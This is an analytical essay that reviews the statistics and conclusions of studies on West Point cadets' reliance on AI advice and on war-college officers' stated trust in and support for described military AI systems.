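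Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take the cadets' caution as further support for their second hypothesis, but the order of the survey weakens that argument. Respondents had just finished ten rounds in which any advice they got was wrong about half the time. Nobody told them this, but cadets who could usually recognise the aircraft would have noticed some of the errors, unlike civilians who were guessing. The cadets' low opinion of AI's accuracy could therefore result partly from the experiment.

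In these samples, trust in AI also did not detectably predict whether someone would follow an algorithm's wrong advice. In the regression on rounds with wrong advice, the coefficient on attitudes to AI was 0.071, with a standard error of 0.116.

### How often people followed wrong advice

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, including those in which the advice was right, as the denominators show. The cadets played 2,360 rounds, and about 1,040 of them (44%) came with an algorithm's advice. Half of those, about 520, were easier rounds, which is close to the denominator of 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, close to the denominator of 1,592.

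Nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. The advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, so the cadets had roughly 258 chances to make this error and the civilians 796. The cadets made it 20 times and the civilians 143 times:

- cadets: 20 / 258 = 7.8%
- civilians: 143 / 796 = 18.0%

The regression by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, which includes only easier rounds with wrong advice from an algorithm, produces almost the same result. Its adjusted rates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

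The denominators could also be counts of disagreements over all ten rounds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe selecting rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, so this count would also come to about 520 and 1,580. But then only about half of the 20 and 143 errors would have happened in the easier rounds. The error rates there would be about 4% and 9%, which does not fit the regression.

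The correction doubles both rates, so the ratio between them stays the same. But the rates themselves matter to anyone deciding how much checking an aid needs. After the correction, a cadet who receives a wrong identification follows it about one time in 12, rather than one time in 26.

The evidence for the gap is solid but not overwhelming, because the cadets made only 20 such errors. The published test (p < 0.001) treats every round as independent, although each person contributed about two. The regression accounts for this repetition and gives a coefficient of −0.937 with a standard error of 0.371, for a p-value of about 0.01. A linear version in the supplement estimates the gap at 10.5 percentage points.

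### How often people rejected correct advice

The aversion figures have a more serious problem. If the advice was right in 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 rounds counted as algorithm aversion make up 89% of those 258. A person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer. The cadets' first answers would therefore have been wrong in at least 89% of the 258 rounds, even though they had just identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

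The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was right, the algorithm agreed, and the cadet kept the answer, which is not aversion. Including these rounds would also explain why the two groups' scores are so similar. The algorithm gave correct advice in only about half of the rounds, so the measure cannot go much above 50%, and any group that seldom changes its answers will score close to that.

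A better measure is how often people kept a wrong answer when correct advice contradicted it. The published figures do not give this rate directly, but practice accuracy can be used in place of the accuracy of first answers. The table shows the steps, and its last three rows are estimates.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with correct advice, assuming half | 258 | 796 |
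| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| First answer already right (77% and 52%) | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong, so advice contradicted it | 59 | 382 |
| Wrong answer kept (aversion count minus agreements) | 30 | 304 |
| Share of contradicting correct advice rejected | 51% | 80% |

By this estimate, cadets rejected correct advice about half the time when it contradicted them, and civilians about four fifths of the time. That would support the third hypothesis, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin decided against.

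It would also change their finding that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Among the cadets, rejections of correct advice would fall from 229 to about 30, compared with 20 acceptances of wrong advice. The test statistics for this finding are also hard to reproduce. They are reported as 339 for the cadets and 683 for the civilians, but the named test, McNemar's, gives about 175 and 384 on the published counts.

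The cadets' 51% rejection rate is imprecise because it comes from subtracting one large number from another. The same calculation would give 76% if the advice had by chance been right in 47% of their rounds, and 29% if it had been right in 53%. Deviations that large are not unusual in 516 rounds. The civilians' rate is less sensitive to chance and would stay between about 70% and 90%.

Practice accuracy is also an imperfect stand-in for the accuracy of first answers in the test rounds. The test rounds were harder, which would lower accuracy, but they came after five rounds of feedback, which could raise it. The civilians' results suggest that they had improved. If only 52% of their first answers were right, they followed contradicting advice 35% of the time when it was wrong and only 20% of the time when it was right, which would be strange for people who were guessing. If 65% were right,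 both rates would be about 28%, and they would have rejected 72% of the correct advice that contradicted them. The supplement contains the questions, sample screens and opinion results, but not the accuracy of first answers in the test rounds.

One comparison does not depend on practice accuracy. With advice split evenly between right and wrong, the algorithm led the civilians to correct about 78 wrong answers and change about 143 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy fell by about four percentage points. The cadets corrected about 29 and got about 20 wrong that they had first answered correctly, so their gains and losses roughly balanced. This is better evidence for Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's central claim than the aversion figures, because it shows that the aid harmed the civilians' accuracy more than the cadets'.

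### Taking advice when you are guessing

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe the cadets as less prone to "cognitive distortion" than the public. But following advice is a distortion only if the person had good reason to prefer their own first answer, and people who are bad at a task have less reason to prefer theirs.

Let q be the probability that a person's first answer is right, and a the probability that the advice is right. If the person and the adviser make their mistakes independently, then when they disagree:

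odds that the advice is right = a / (1 − a) × (1 − q) / q

For someone at chance, q is 0.5 and the second fraction equals 1. The odds are then those of the adviser being right, so that person does best by always following any adviser that is right more than half the time. More generally, switching is the better choice whenever a is greater than q.

Suppose a cadet and a civilian both believe that the algorithm is right 70% of the time, and both disagree with its answer. The civilian got 52% of the practice aircraft right, so the formula gives a 68% chance that the algorithm is right, and the civilian should switch. The cadet got 77% right, which lowers the chance to 41%, so the cadet should keep the first answer. They behave differently even though they are equally rational and trust the algorithm equally.

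The algorithm was right only half the time. A civilian with 52% accuracy who followed all its advice would have lost two percentage points of accuracy, and a cadet with 77% accuracy would have lost 27. The civilians may have been better than 52% by the time the test began, in which case relying on the algorithm lowered their accuracy more. But they could not have known how poor the advice was, so listening to it was still reasonable.

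So part of the gap could come from the cadets being better at recognising aircraft, even if they had learned nothing about AI.

### Whether education explains the gap

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin adjusted their regression for practice accuracy, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, and still found that the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Practice accuracy did not predict this error.

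Adjusting for practice scores removes only part of the difference in skill between the groups, because five practice rounds measure skill poorly. The rest of the difference remains in the estimated effect of being a cadet. In the nine-country survey, the number of practice aircraft people got right had a standard deviation of 1.21. If everyone had been equally skilled, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.12, so most of the variation in scores was noise.

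The cadets got 1.25 more practice aircraft right than the civilians. At the 1.1 percentage points per aircraft that Horowitz and Kahn found, this difference would account for roughly 1.4 points of the nine-point gap in switching (14% versus 23%). But about four fifths of the variation in scores was luck, so the effect of real skill could be up to five times as large, or about seven points. That is an upper limit because a lucky score can also make people more confident.

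Sex makes a smaller difference. Women in the earlier survey switched their answers on an algorithm's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than men. Women made up 57% of the civilians and 28% of the cadets, so this would explain about one point of the gap between the two groups.

Effort may matter more. The civilians were answering a survey run by polling firms, while the cadets had been invited by their course director to do a task that resembled work some of them may one day do. The cadets earned bonus points for finishing, regardless of accuracy, but they may still have tried harder. A careful person should do better than 52% in untimed practice. Carelessness can also look like automation bias, because participants have to give their answer again on the final screen. Someone who clicked at random both times would appear to follow wrong advice in a quarter of the rounds that contained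 it.

### Three years and nine countries

The civilians took the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give three reasons to think the gap does not spoil the comparison. The aircraft task had not changed and needs no knowledge of technology. It is unclear that much had changed for the average person, especially outside the United States. And even if people knew a little more about AI, most would still be at the early stage of the curve from the first study.

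The first reason is sound with regard to ability. The second applies better to the general public than to people the cadets' age. According to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT, about double the share*, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, compared with 58% of those under 30. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* puts the share of under-30s at 33% in 2023. Many civilian students in 2025 must have seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer, which nobody in the 2022 sample could have seen ChatGPT do. That experience might have made them more careful, or convenience might have made them less so. Without a civilian sample from 2025, there is no way to separate the effect of those three years from the effect of West Point.

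The third reason, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, is that the cadets began further along the curve, towards accurate calibration. The fitted curve from the nine-country survey fits this argument poorly. It peaks at a background score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41, or about 0.39 with the original weights, so by that equation their reliance should have been close to the maximum. The unadjusted plot, in which reliance falls after about 0.2, fits the argument better.

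The cadets and civilians also differ in nationality, and the regression has no term for country, although the nine-country analysis did. If each country supplied an equal share of the 702 civilians, about 80 were Americans, and they would have provided around 90 of the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave wrong advice. A comparison between the cadets and these Americans would be imprecise, but it would show whether the gap is in the same direction. It would be better to survey new respondents, such as American students surveyed in the same month as the cadets, or reserve officer cadets at civilian universities.

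### What the cadets had been taught

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that explaining the gap is beyond their study's scope, but they conclude that the study provides some initial evidence that military personnel can use AI safely and effectively with training and habituation. Defense One's article *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* goes further and presents the training effect as the finding. It also describes the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, although the aid in the experiment gave only a one-line identification of an aircraft.

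It is plausible that training helps. Kahn and colleagues (2024) use accidents in cars, airliners and air defence to argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. West Point was also teaching cadets about AI before the survey, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". West Point Magazine (2025) describes efforts to teach cadets what AI can and cannot do, and Grazier's *Embracing the Future* (2025) covers the use of AI in their education.

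It is much less clear what the 236 respondents had studied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite West Point's account of its AI teaching, *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which says all cadets will learn core skills in working with AI. But the introductory course it describes, AI105, became compulsory for first-year cadets only with the Class of 2029, who entered in the summer of 2025. The survey took place in May, before they arrived, so none of the respondents can have been in that class.

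The survey's familiarity score covers formal education in AI, but the background index that includes it did not predict who would follow wrong advice. If lessons about AI explained the gap, adjusting for that index should have removed some of it, though the index is a crude measure of what anyone learned. Comparing cadets who had formal AI education with those who had none would test this more directly, although few errors would be left to compare.

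An AI index would not measure other parts of a military education. Cadets practise making decisions under time pressure and defending them to superiors, which might make them slower to abandon a first judgment, even when the aid is right. The people who apply to West Point and get in may also have been harder to sway before they arrived. A single survey of cadets cannot separate the effects of the academy's training from those of selection.

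Even if training explains the cadets' results, those results may not apply to the wider force. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed the way forward.

West Point's new course, AI105, allows a better test. Researchers could give the aircraft task to the Class of 2028 and, a year later, to the Class of 2029, when its members reach the same point in their degrees. Both classes would have chosen the same academy, passed the same selection process and answered for the same bonus points, but AI105 would have been required for every cadet only in the Class of 2029. If that class followed less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, the case for training would be much stronger.

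## War-college officers rating described AI systems

Officers at two American war colleges read descriptions of AI systems and rated how much they trusted each one, whereas the West Point cadets had to decide whether to act on advice. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran the survey in October 2023 and published the results in January 2026. Nearly 100 officers rated nine descriptions each, for a total of over 800 ratings.

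The ratings measure stated trust, not reliance. The results show fairly clearly which features made these officers more or less trusting. They give much weaker support to Lushenko's claims about AI in strategic decisions, including decisions about going to war, because the officers read about a new technology in a war that had already begun.

### Nine features, varied at random

Lushenko asked the officers to imagine that the United States was fighting a major war against an equally strong opponent, and that the Army had begun using a new military technology that relied on AI. A list then described the circumstances in which the Army used the technology, and the results. Software chose each item on the list at random from a set of equally likely options. The officers then rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

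| Feature | Possible levels | Sample profile |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air, space | Air |
| Purpose | Strikes, intelligence collection, communications relay, protection | Strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial, maximum | Maximum |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed-initiative, full | Full |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to 1,000–2,000 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 to more than 200–220 | 0–2 |
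| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium, high | High |
| Regulation | None, US, international | International |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel, Saudi Arabia | China |

The right-hand column shows one profile that the software could have drawn. "Mixed-initiative" means that a person keeps some control over the system. The numbers of casualties and of soldiers saved rise in steps that include 20–22 and 200–220. According to one officer's comment, the highest casualty level was "1k–2k". These levels allow tens of thousands of profiles, so the officers rated only a small fraction.

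Conjoint experiments state many features at once because people fill in whatever a description leaves out. An officer who learns only that a weapon is autonomous may assume that it is also inaccurate and distrust it for that reason. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) cite an earlier immigration survey that changed an immigrant's face, name and country together, so nobody could tell which had affected the answers. When features vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of each. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko argued that research on drones had often failed to distinguish between the aircraft, the type of mission and remote warfare in general, and that studies of AI should examine it at "the attribute level".

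Lushenko registered the study in advance, added a question to catch inattentive respondents, and showed each officer the same scenario before and after the nine profiles. The two ratings of that scenario agreed 87% of the time, which suggests that most officers were reading and not clicking at random. His limits on completion time, one minute and ten minutes, were a weaker check, because an officer who finished in one minute would have had about five seconds to read the nine features in each of the eleven scenarios.

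### From ratings to effects

Lushenko converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. A rating of 3, the midpoint, becomes 0.50, and a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. Multiplying an effect by 4 converts it back to points on the original scale.

He reports two kinds of statistic. One is the marginal mean, the average rating of all profiles that share one level of a feature, whatever their other features. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes it as a measure of how favourably people view that level. Profiles with maximum precision averaged 0.70, those with substantial precision 0.62 and those with moderate precision 0.59.

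The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the rating when one feature moves from a baseline level to another. Hainmueller and colleagues explain it as a hypothetical calculation. Suppose an officer would give the sample profile a 3, and would give the same profile a 2 if its precision were moderate instead of maximum. For that officer and that profile, maximum precision is worth one point, or 0.25 on the shorter scale. The AMCE is the average of all such differences, over every officer and every combination of the other features:

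AMCE of maximum precision = average of (rating with maximum precision − rating of the same profile with moderate precision)

The software drew the features at random, so profiles with maximum precision and profiles with moderate precision differed in other respects only by chance. The difference between their marginal means therefore estimates the AMCE, without any officer having to rate both versions. That difference is 0.70 − 0.59 = 0.11, or a little under half a point on the five-point scale.

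The same figures can be used to predict how the officers would have rated the sample profile. Averaging the marginal means for the three precision levels gives an overall mean of about 0.64. Each feature raises or lowers the prediction by the difference between its marginal mean and 0.64.

| Feature of the sample profile | Marginal mean | Gap from 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | +0.06 |
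| Full autonomy | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Highest civilian casualties | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| 0–2 soldiers saved | 0.58 | −0.06 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | +0.03 |

The figure for strikes is a published mean minus a published effect. The platform and the Chinese users make almost no difference. The gaps add up to −0.19, so the predicted rating is 0.45, or 2.8 on the five-point scale, just below the midpoint. If the system had caused 0–2 civilian casualties instead of 1,000–2,000, the prediction would rise by 0.31, to 0.76, or 4.0. Adding the gaps assumes that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, so the prediction would be wrong if, for example, officers cared more about precision in a lethal system than in a harmless one.

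The war-college officers gave ratings, so these effects are changes in an average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability that officers trust the system. That wording comes from experiments in which people choose between profiles. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), for example, defines the AMCE as the average change in the probability that someone chooses a profile. Hainmueller and colleagues treat choices and ratings as separate kinds of outcome.

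The AMCE measures a change in the average rating, so an effect of −0.31 does not mean that 31% fewer officers trusted the system. An AMCE of −0.25, for example, is a one-point drop in the average. If every officer moved from 4 to 3, the share giving a rating of 4 or 5 would fall from 100% to zero, but if every officer moved from 3 to 2, that share would stay at zero.

### What raised and lowered trust

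| Change in the profile | Effect (0 to 1) | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties: highest instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision: maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Autonomy: full instead of mixed-initiative | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Regulation: international instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Purpose: intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
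| Purpose: protection instead of strikes | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Contribution to the mission: high instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, but they also had by far the widest range. They went from almost none to more than a thousand, while precision went only from moderate to maximum. If the casualty scale had stopped at 20–22, the effect would probably have been much smaller. The table therefore does not show that officers care roughly three times as much about civilians as about precision.

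Several officers wrote that they had weighed civilian casualties against soldiers saved. One would accept civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers". But Lushenko found that, on average, the officers' trust depended more on harm to civilians than on the number of soldiers saved. He also found that ratings fell once civilian deaths went above 20–22, however much the system contributed to the mission.

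Lushenko also concludes from the figures on soldiers that officers expect to lose at least 20 to 22 of them in a war, about half a platoon. His reason seems to be that saving so few did not clearly raise trust, since the estimated effect of 0.04 was not statistically significant. But an effect of 0.05 for a high contribution to the mission was significant, and he counts it as a finding. A difference of 0.01 between two estimates is a poor basis for saying that officers care about the mission but accept losing these soldiers. The profiles also listed only soldiers saved, so no officer rated a system by how many soldiers died.

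A high contribution to the mission raised trust by only 0.05, less than half as much as maximum precision did. His claim that risk and mission contribution had the strongest effects on trust is therefore true only of the risk to civilians.

Most of the gain from precision came at the top of the range. The average rose from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.62 at substantial precision and 0.70 at maximum precision. One officer asked for "precision above 95 percent accuracy" in strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. That standard is demanding in some settings but weak where real threats are rare, as in missile defence.

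In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 reserve officer cadets, who gave more than 4,000 ratings (*Trust but verify*, 2024). Lushenko reports that the cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

The AMCEs alone could not establish that difference. The cadets' AMCE for maximum precision would be zero whether they rated every level of precision 0.70 or 0.59, but only at 0.70 would they be more willing than the officers to accept moderate precision. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, show that comparisons of AMCEs between groups can change sign depending on the baseline, and they recommend comparing marginal means instead.

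### Human control and regulation

Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for mixed-initiative systems. Manual systems fell between them, at about 0.64 if the overall mean is right, and Lushenko found that manual systems differed significantly from both. The officers trusted a system most when a person and a machine shared the work, the arrangement closest to an AI decision aid, so they did not simply prefer more human control.

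The officers' comments were often more absolute than their ratings. "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight," one officer wrote. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI was a big part of the future. If that officer meant it literally, no record of accuracy would be enough, and the officer would show algorithm aversion when given an actual recommendation. But the average rating for full autonomy was above the midpoint, at about 3.4 out of 5.

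Officers were especially wary of autonomous strikes. Lushenko reports a coefficient of −0.12, or about half a point, for combining full autonomy with strikes. The coefficients for combining mixed-initiative control with communications relay and with protection were both +0.11. The direction fits the comments, but the size is hard to interpret. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* explains that conventional interaction effects depend on the baseline. If −0.12 is the effect of full autonomy among strike systems alone, it is only slightly worse than full autonomy's average effect of −0.09. If it is an additional penalty for combining the two, the officers objected to autonomous strikes far more than to other autonomous systems. Lushenko's 2024 account fits the second reading somewhat better, since it describes trust falling "sharply" for autonomous lethal operations.

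The officers clearly preferred regulated systems to unregulated ones, but had no clear preference between international and US regulation. Systems averaged 0.67 under international regulation, 0.66 under US regulation and about 0.58 with no regulation. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. These ratings give little support to Lushenko's emphasis on international regulation, though one officer shared it, arguing that oversight from abroad was needed to ensure that the military complied with international law and not just American law.

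This weakens one of the article's recommendations. Lushenko suggests that leaders could increase trust by explaining how policy on autonomous systems relates to international law. Explaining how American rules constrain the systems might work just as well, and the survey tested neither explanation.

He also found that officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI gave higher ratings, by 0.14. This is a correlation, because the software did not vary congressional approval, and officers gave their opinion on it after rating the profiles. Officers who favour approval may differ from the others in many ways, and the profiles could have influenced what they said about Congress. In places he nevertheless writes as if authorisation by Congress would itself increase trust.

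### Platforms and other countries

Lushenko expected more trust in ground-based systems, because ground combat is more vivid to decision-makers, and more trust in systems that adversaries also used, because of great-power competition. He found neither effect, and marginal means were around 0.65 for every platform and every country.

The result for platforms is easy to believe, and one officer called the domain "unimportant". The result for other countries could hide opposite reactions. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that an AMCE near zero shows only that the average effect is weak, since a feature may raise some people's ratings and lower others'. Some officers lost confidence when adversaries had the technology. One reasoned that if China had adopted it, the Chinese might also have developed ways to counter it. Others may have reacted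 as Lushenko expected, thinking that the United States must not fall behind.

The list of countries also limits what he could test, because every profile named another country as a user and the baseline was Saudi Arabia. The survey can compare trust in a system that China uses with trust in one that Saudi Arabia uses, but it cannot show whether officers would trust a system more or less if no other country had it.

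### How sceptical the officers were

The officers' ratings suggest that their trust in AI was moderate and conditional. The average was about 3.6 out of 5, above the midpoint. Of the marginal means Lushenko reports, only the one for the highest civilian casualties fell below the midpoint, at 0.47, or 2.9 out of 5. His 2024 conclusion that service members "question the merits" of working with AI in a war against a near-peer adversary describes these results less accurately.

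Even that average depends on the mix of profiles. Because every level was equally likely, systems that harmed more than a thousand civilians appeared as often as systems that harmed almost none. A more realistic mix would include fewer of the most harmful systems, and its average rating would presumably be higher.

The effects of individual features also depend on the mix of systems. If officers care about regulation mainly when a system is dangerous, a survey of mostly dangerous systems will overstate how much regulation matters for ordinary ones. Hainmueller and colleagues note that researchers can reduce this problem by weighting profiles to match the real world. In their own experiment on immigration, they also excluded implausible combinations, such as a doctor with no college education.

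Lushenko excluded no profiles. He acknowledges that some may have looked unrealistic, such as a communications relay that caused civilian casualties, but argues that odd combinations resemble the uncertainty of military planning. That argument is not very convincing, because planners who lack information know they lack it, whereas these officers had complete descriptions, some of which made little sense. An officer who read that a radio relay had harmed 200 civilians might have ignored the figure or assumed that the relay was guiding missiles.

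Lushenko also says that the results contradict claims that service members uncritically defer to machines. The ratings do show that officers distinguish between systems described to them, but they don't measure deference, because no one in the survey received an answer from a machine. In the aircraft task, similar trust scores did not mean similar reliance.

### War room or battlefield

Lushenko's article appeared in a collection on AI and the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in their introduction to the collection, *Computer says, “war”*, define its subject as states' decisions on "whether and when to wage war". They distinguish this from the use of AI on the battlefield, where systems recommend or attack targets. They describe Lushenko's study as the first experimental evidence on what shapes service members' trust in AI in strategic deliberations.

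The officers read about technology that the Army was using on the battlefield, in a war already under way, to carry out strikes, collect intelligence, relay communications or protect troops. None of these uses involved advising a president or a commander on whether to start, escalate or end a war.

Lushenko originally described the survey in those terms. His account, which the Modern War Institute at West Point published in January 2024, opens with autonomous weapons in Gaza, Libya and Ukraine and presents the results as evidence about whether service members will work with AI on the battlefield. The 2026 article reports the same survey and quotes several of the same comments, but presents them as explanations of trust in AI at the strategic level. The Modern War Institute also included the earlier account in its collection *Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), published in the same month as the article.

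Lushenko argues for the broader reading. Senior officers' job is to fit tactical operations into campaign plans, and campaign plans into strategic aims such as deterrence or ending a war, so they may use the same considerations at each level. He also cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers used similar factors to judge AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions.

This point has some merit. An officer who wants a targeting system to be accurate and accountable will probably want the same of a system that assesses an enemy's intentions. Intelligence collection is also one of the four purposes, and Erskine and Miller note that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about war by helping to collect and analyze intelligence.

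But the same article cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. This research includes a separate four-scenario experiment by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. If officers make that distinction, their ratings of one kind of system may not predict their ratings of the other.

Some of the features would also change meaning. For a strike system, high precision means rarely misidentifying a target, which testers can measure over thousands of trials. A system that predicts whether a rival will invade next month has very few comparable cases to learn from, so nobody could estimate its precision as confidently. If its advice led to a war, the casualties would depend on everything both sides did afterwards.

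Another difficulty is that about a third of the profiles described fully autonomous systems, which would leave no recommendation for a person to accept or reject. The ratings of those systems are evidence of how officers feel about handing over a decision, but only weak evidence of how they would treat advice.

Lushenko suggests that anyone who doubts the argument could add scenarios about deterrence or war termination to his survey. Randomly varying the opening prompt would be a sharper test. Half of the officers would read about a new technology in an ongoing war, and the other half about a system advising the president on whether to enter one. The features that apply to both would stay the same. If precision, human control and regulation had similar effects in both groups, the case for treating the levels alike would be much stronger.

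### Rating a system after the event

Each profile included the outcome, so before giving a rating the war-college officers knew how many civilians would be harmed, how many soldiers would be saved and whether the mission would succeed. An officer who has to accept or reject a recommendation does not yet know any of this.

This makes it harder to interpret the ratings as trust. An officer could expect a system to hit its target and still object to the number of civilians nearby. Lushenko defines trust by expected performance, not by whether the conduct is rightful, but officers who disapproved of the casualties could express that only on the trust scale. The effect of −0.31 probably combines doubts about the system with moral disapproval of the casualties.

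Stating the outcome may also have reduced the apparent importance of precision. A precise weapon is desirable partly because it should harm fewer civilians, but the survey listed casualties alongside precision, so officers did not need to infer them. Without the outcomes, maximum precision might have raised trust by more than 0.11.

The order of the profiles could also have mattered. An officer who had just read about a thousand casualties might have found 200 less shocking than an officer who saw 200 first. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend checking for such carryover by comparing ratings of the first profile with ratings of later ones.

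Lushenko also concedes that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. He acknowledges that it measured attitudes at only one time, so it cannot show how trust changes as officers gain experience or as AI improves, and he cites research finding that high initial trust tends to erode when systems make errors. He leaves open whether the results hold in other countries. In his 2024 account, he calls the respondents a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. The article describes them as representative of senior officers at the two colleges, a stronger claim than volunteers alone can support.

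A small change would make the survey more like the decisions officers face. Officers could first read only what they would know beforehand, such as the system's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and rate their trust in it. They could then receive a recommendation from the system, accept or reject it, and learn the outcome before rating their trust again. The first rating would measure expectation, the choice would measure reliance, and the difference between the two ratings would show how much a bad outcome lowers trust.

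## Trust, support and rank

In October 2023, the same month as the survey on described systems, Lushenko ran a second experiment at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He asked officers to rate both their trust in an AI technology and their support for it. These ratings measure stated attitudes rather than reliance, because no officer received a recommendation.

Lushenko (2023) concluded in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may support a technology they don't trust. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the article in November 2023 under the headline *AI and the future of warfare*. His firmest result is that officers are wary of AI that directs strategy without human supervision. The gap between trust and support is harder to interpret, because the American public shows a similar gap even for systems with no autonomy.

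### Four scenarios and a baseline

Lushenko randomly assigned each officer to read one of five scenarios. Four varied whether the AI was used for tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the war as a whole, and whether a human or a machine was in control. The baseline scenario specified neither.

| Decisions | Oversight | What happens | Lushenko's name |
|---|---|---|---|
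| Tactical | Human | People direct machines in combat, for example to destroy an enemy arms store | Centaur |
| Tactical | Machine | Machines direct people in combat, such as foot patrols or fighter formations | Minotaur |
| Strategic | Human | AI forecasts the enemy's moves and compares strategies, and people supervise | Mosaic |
| Strategic | Machine | AI has wide freedom to shape the course of the war | Singleton, or "AI general" |

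A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, and a minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body. Only the two scenarios with human oversight involve something like an AI decision aid.

Compared with the baseline group, officers' trust was 18.8% lower for strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for those under human oversight. Their support for strategic decisions under machine oversight was also 18.3% lower. Officers gave the most support to tactical use under machine oversight, where Lushenko reports a change of about 6.5%. He appears to mean a rise, but his wording could also describe a smaller fall than the others.

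Both falls in trust were statistically significant when he compared group averages. When he estimated the change in the probability that officers trusted the technology, only the fall under machine oversight was significant, so the evidence that officers distrust strategic aids under human oversight is borderline. The 18.3% fall in support was about as significant as the matching fall in trust. He does not say whether the 6.5% change was significant.

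Lushenko concludes that officers "consistently prefer human control of AI". The trust ratings for strategic decisions support this, since machine oversight lowered trust by a further 8.3 percentage points. But at the tactical level, officers supported machine oversight more than human oversight, so the preference was not consistent across trust and support.

The percentages are also harder to interpret because the baseline describes an unspecified AI technology, which officers have to imagine. They may picture something familiar, such as a Reaper drone whose crew makes the targeting decisions. The 10.5% fall for a strategic aid would then be relative to a drone. Comparing the four scenarios with each other avoids this problem, because each describes the decisions and the oversight.

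### How many officers it would take

Lushenko does not report how many officers were in each group. If about 100 took part, as in the survey on described systems, each of the five groups had about 20.

Lushenko's percentages are probably shares of the baseline group's average rating. *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the American public that he co-wrote, reported one fall in trust as both 18.73% and 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The two figures match if the percentage is a share of a control-group average of about 3.4. If the officers' baseline averaged 3, an 18.8% fall would be 0.56 points and a 10.5% fall would be 0.32 points.

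The number of people needed per group for a difference of d points to be significant at the 5% level is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings. The table assumes that it was 1 point, slightly less than among the public.

| Comparison of trust ratings | Difference in points | Officers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, machine oversight, against baseline | 0.56 | 25 |
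| Strategic, human oversight, against baseline | 0.32 | 78 |
| The two strategic scenarios against each other | 0.25 | 124 |

Groups of 20 would have been too small to detect any of these differences. Since Lushenko found the first two significant, he probably had more officers, less varied ratings or a looser significance threshold. His 2026 article uses a 10% threshold, but even at that level, detecting the smaller fall would take about 55 officers per group. The comparison between the two strategic scenarios, which bears on whether human oversight increases trust, needs the most officers, and he does not report a test of it.

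He describes the war-college sample as a "hard test" because older, experienced officers may be inclined to distrust AI. That makes their support for some uses more impressive, but the sample is not a hard test for finding distrust, which was already expected.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

An officer can report low trust in an AI system and high support for using it without contradiction, because the trust question concerns how well the system performs, while the support question invites a comparison with doing without it. Suppose a ship's crew stops 50 of every 100 incoming missiles and would stop 70 with a new AI system. An officer who expects 30 missiles to get through has good reason not to call the system reliable, but also to want it on board.

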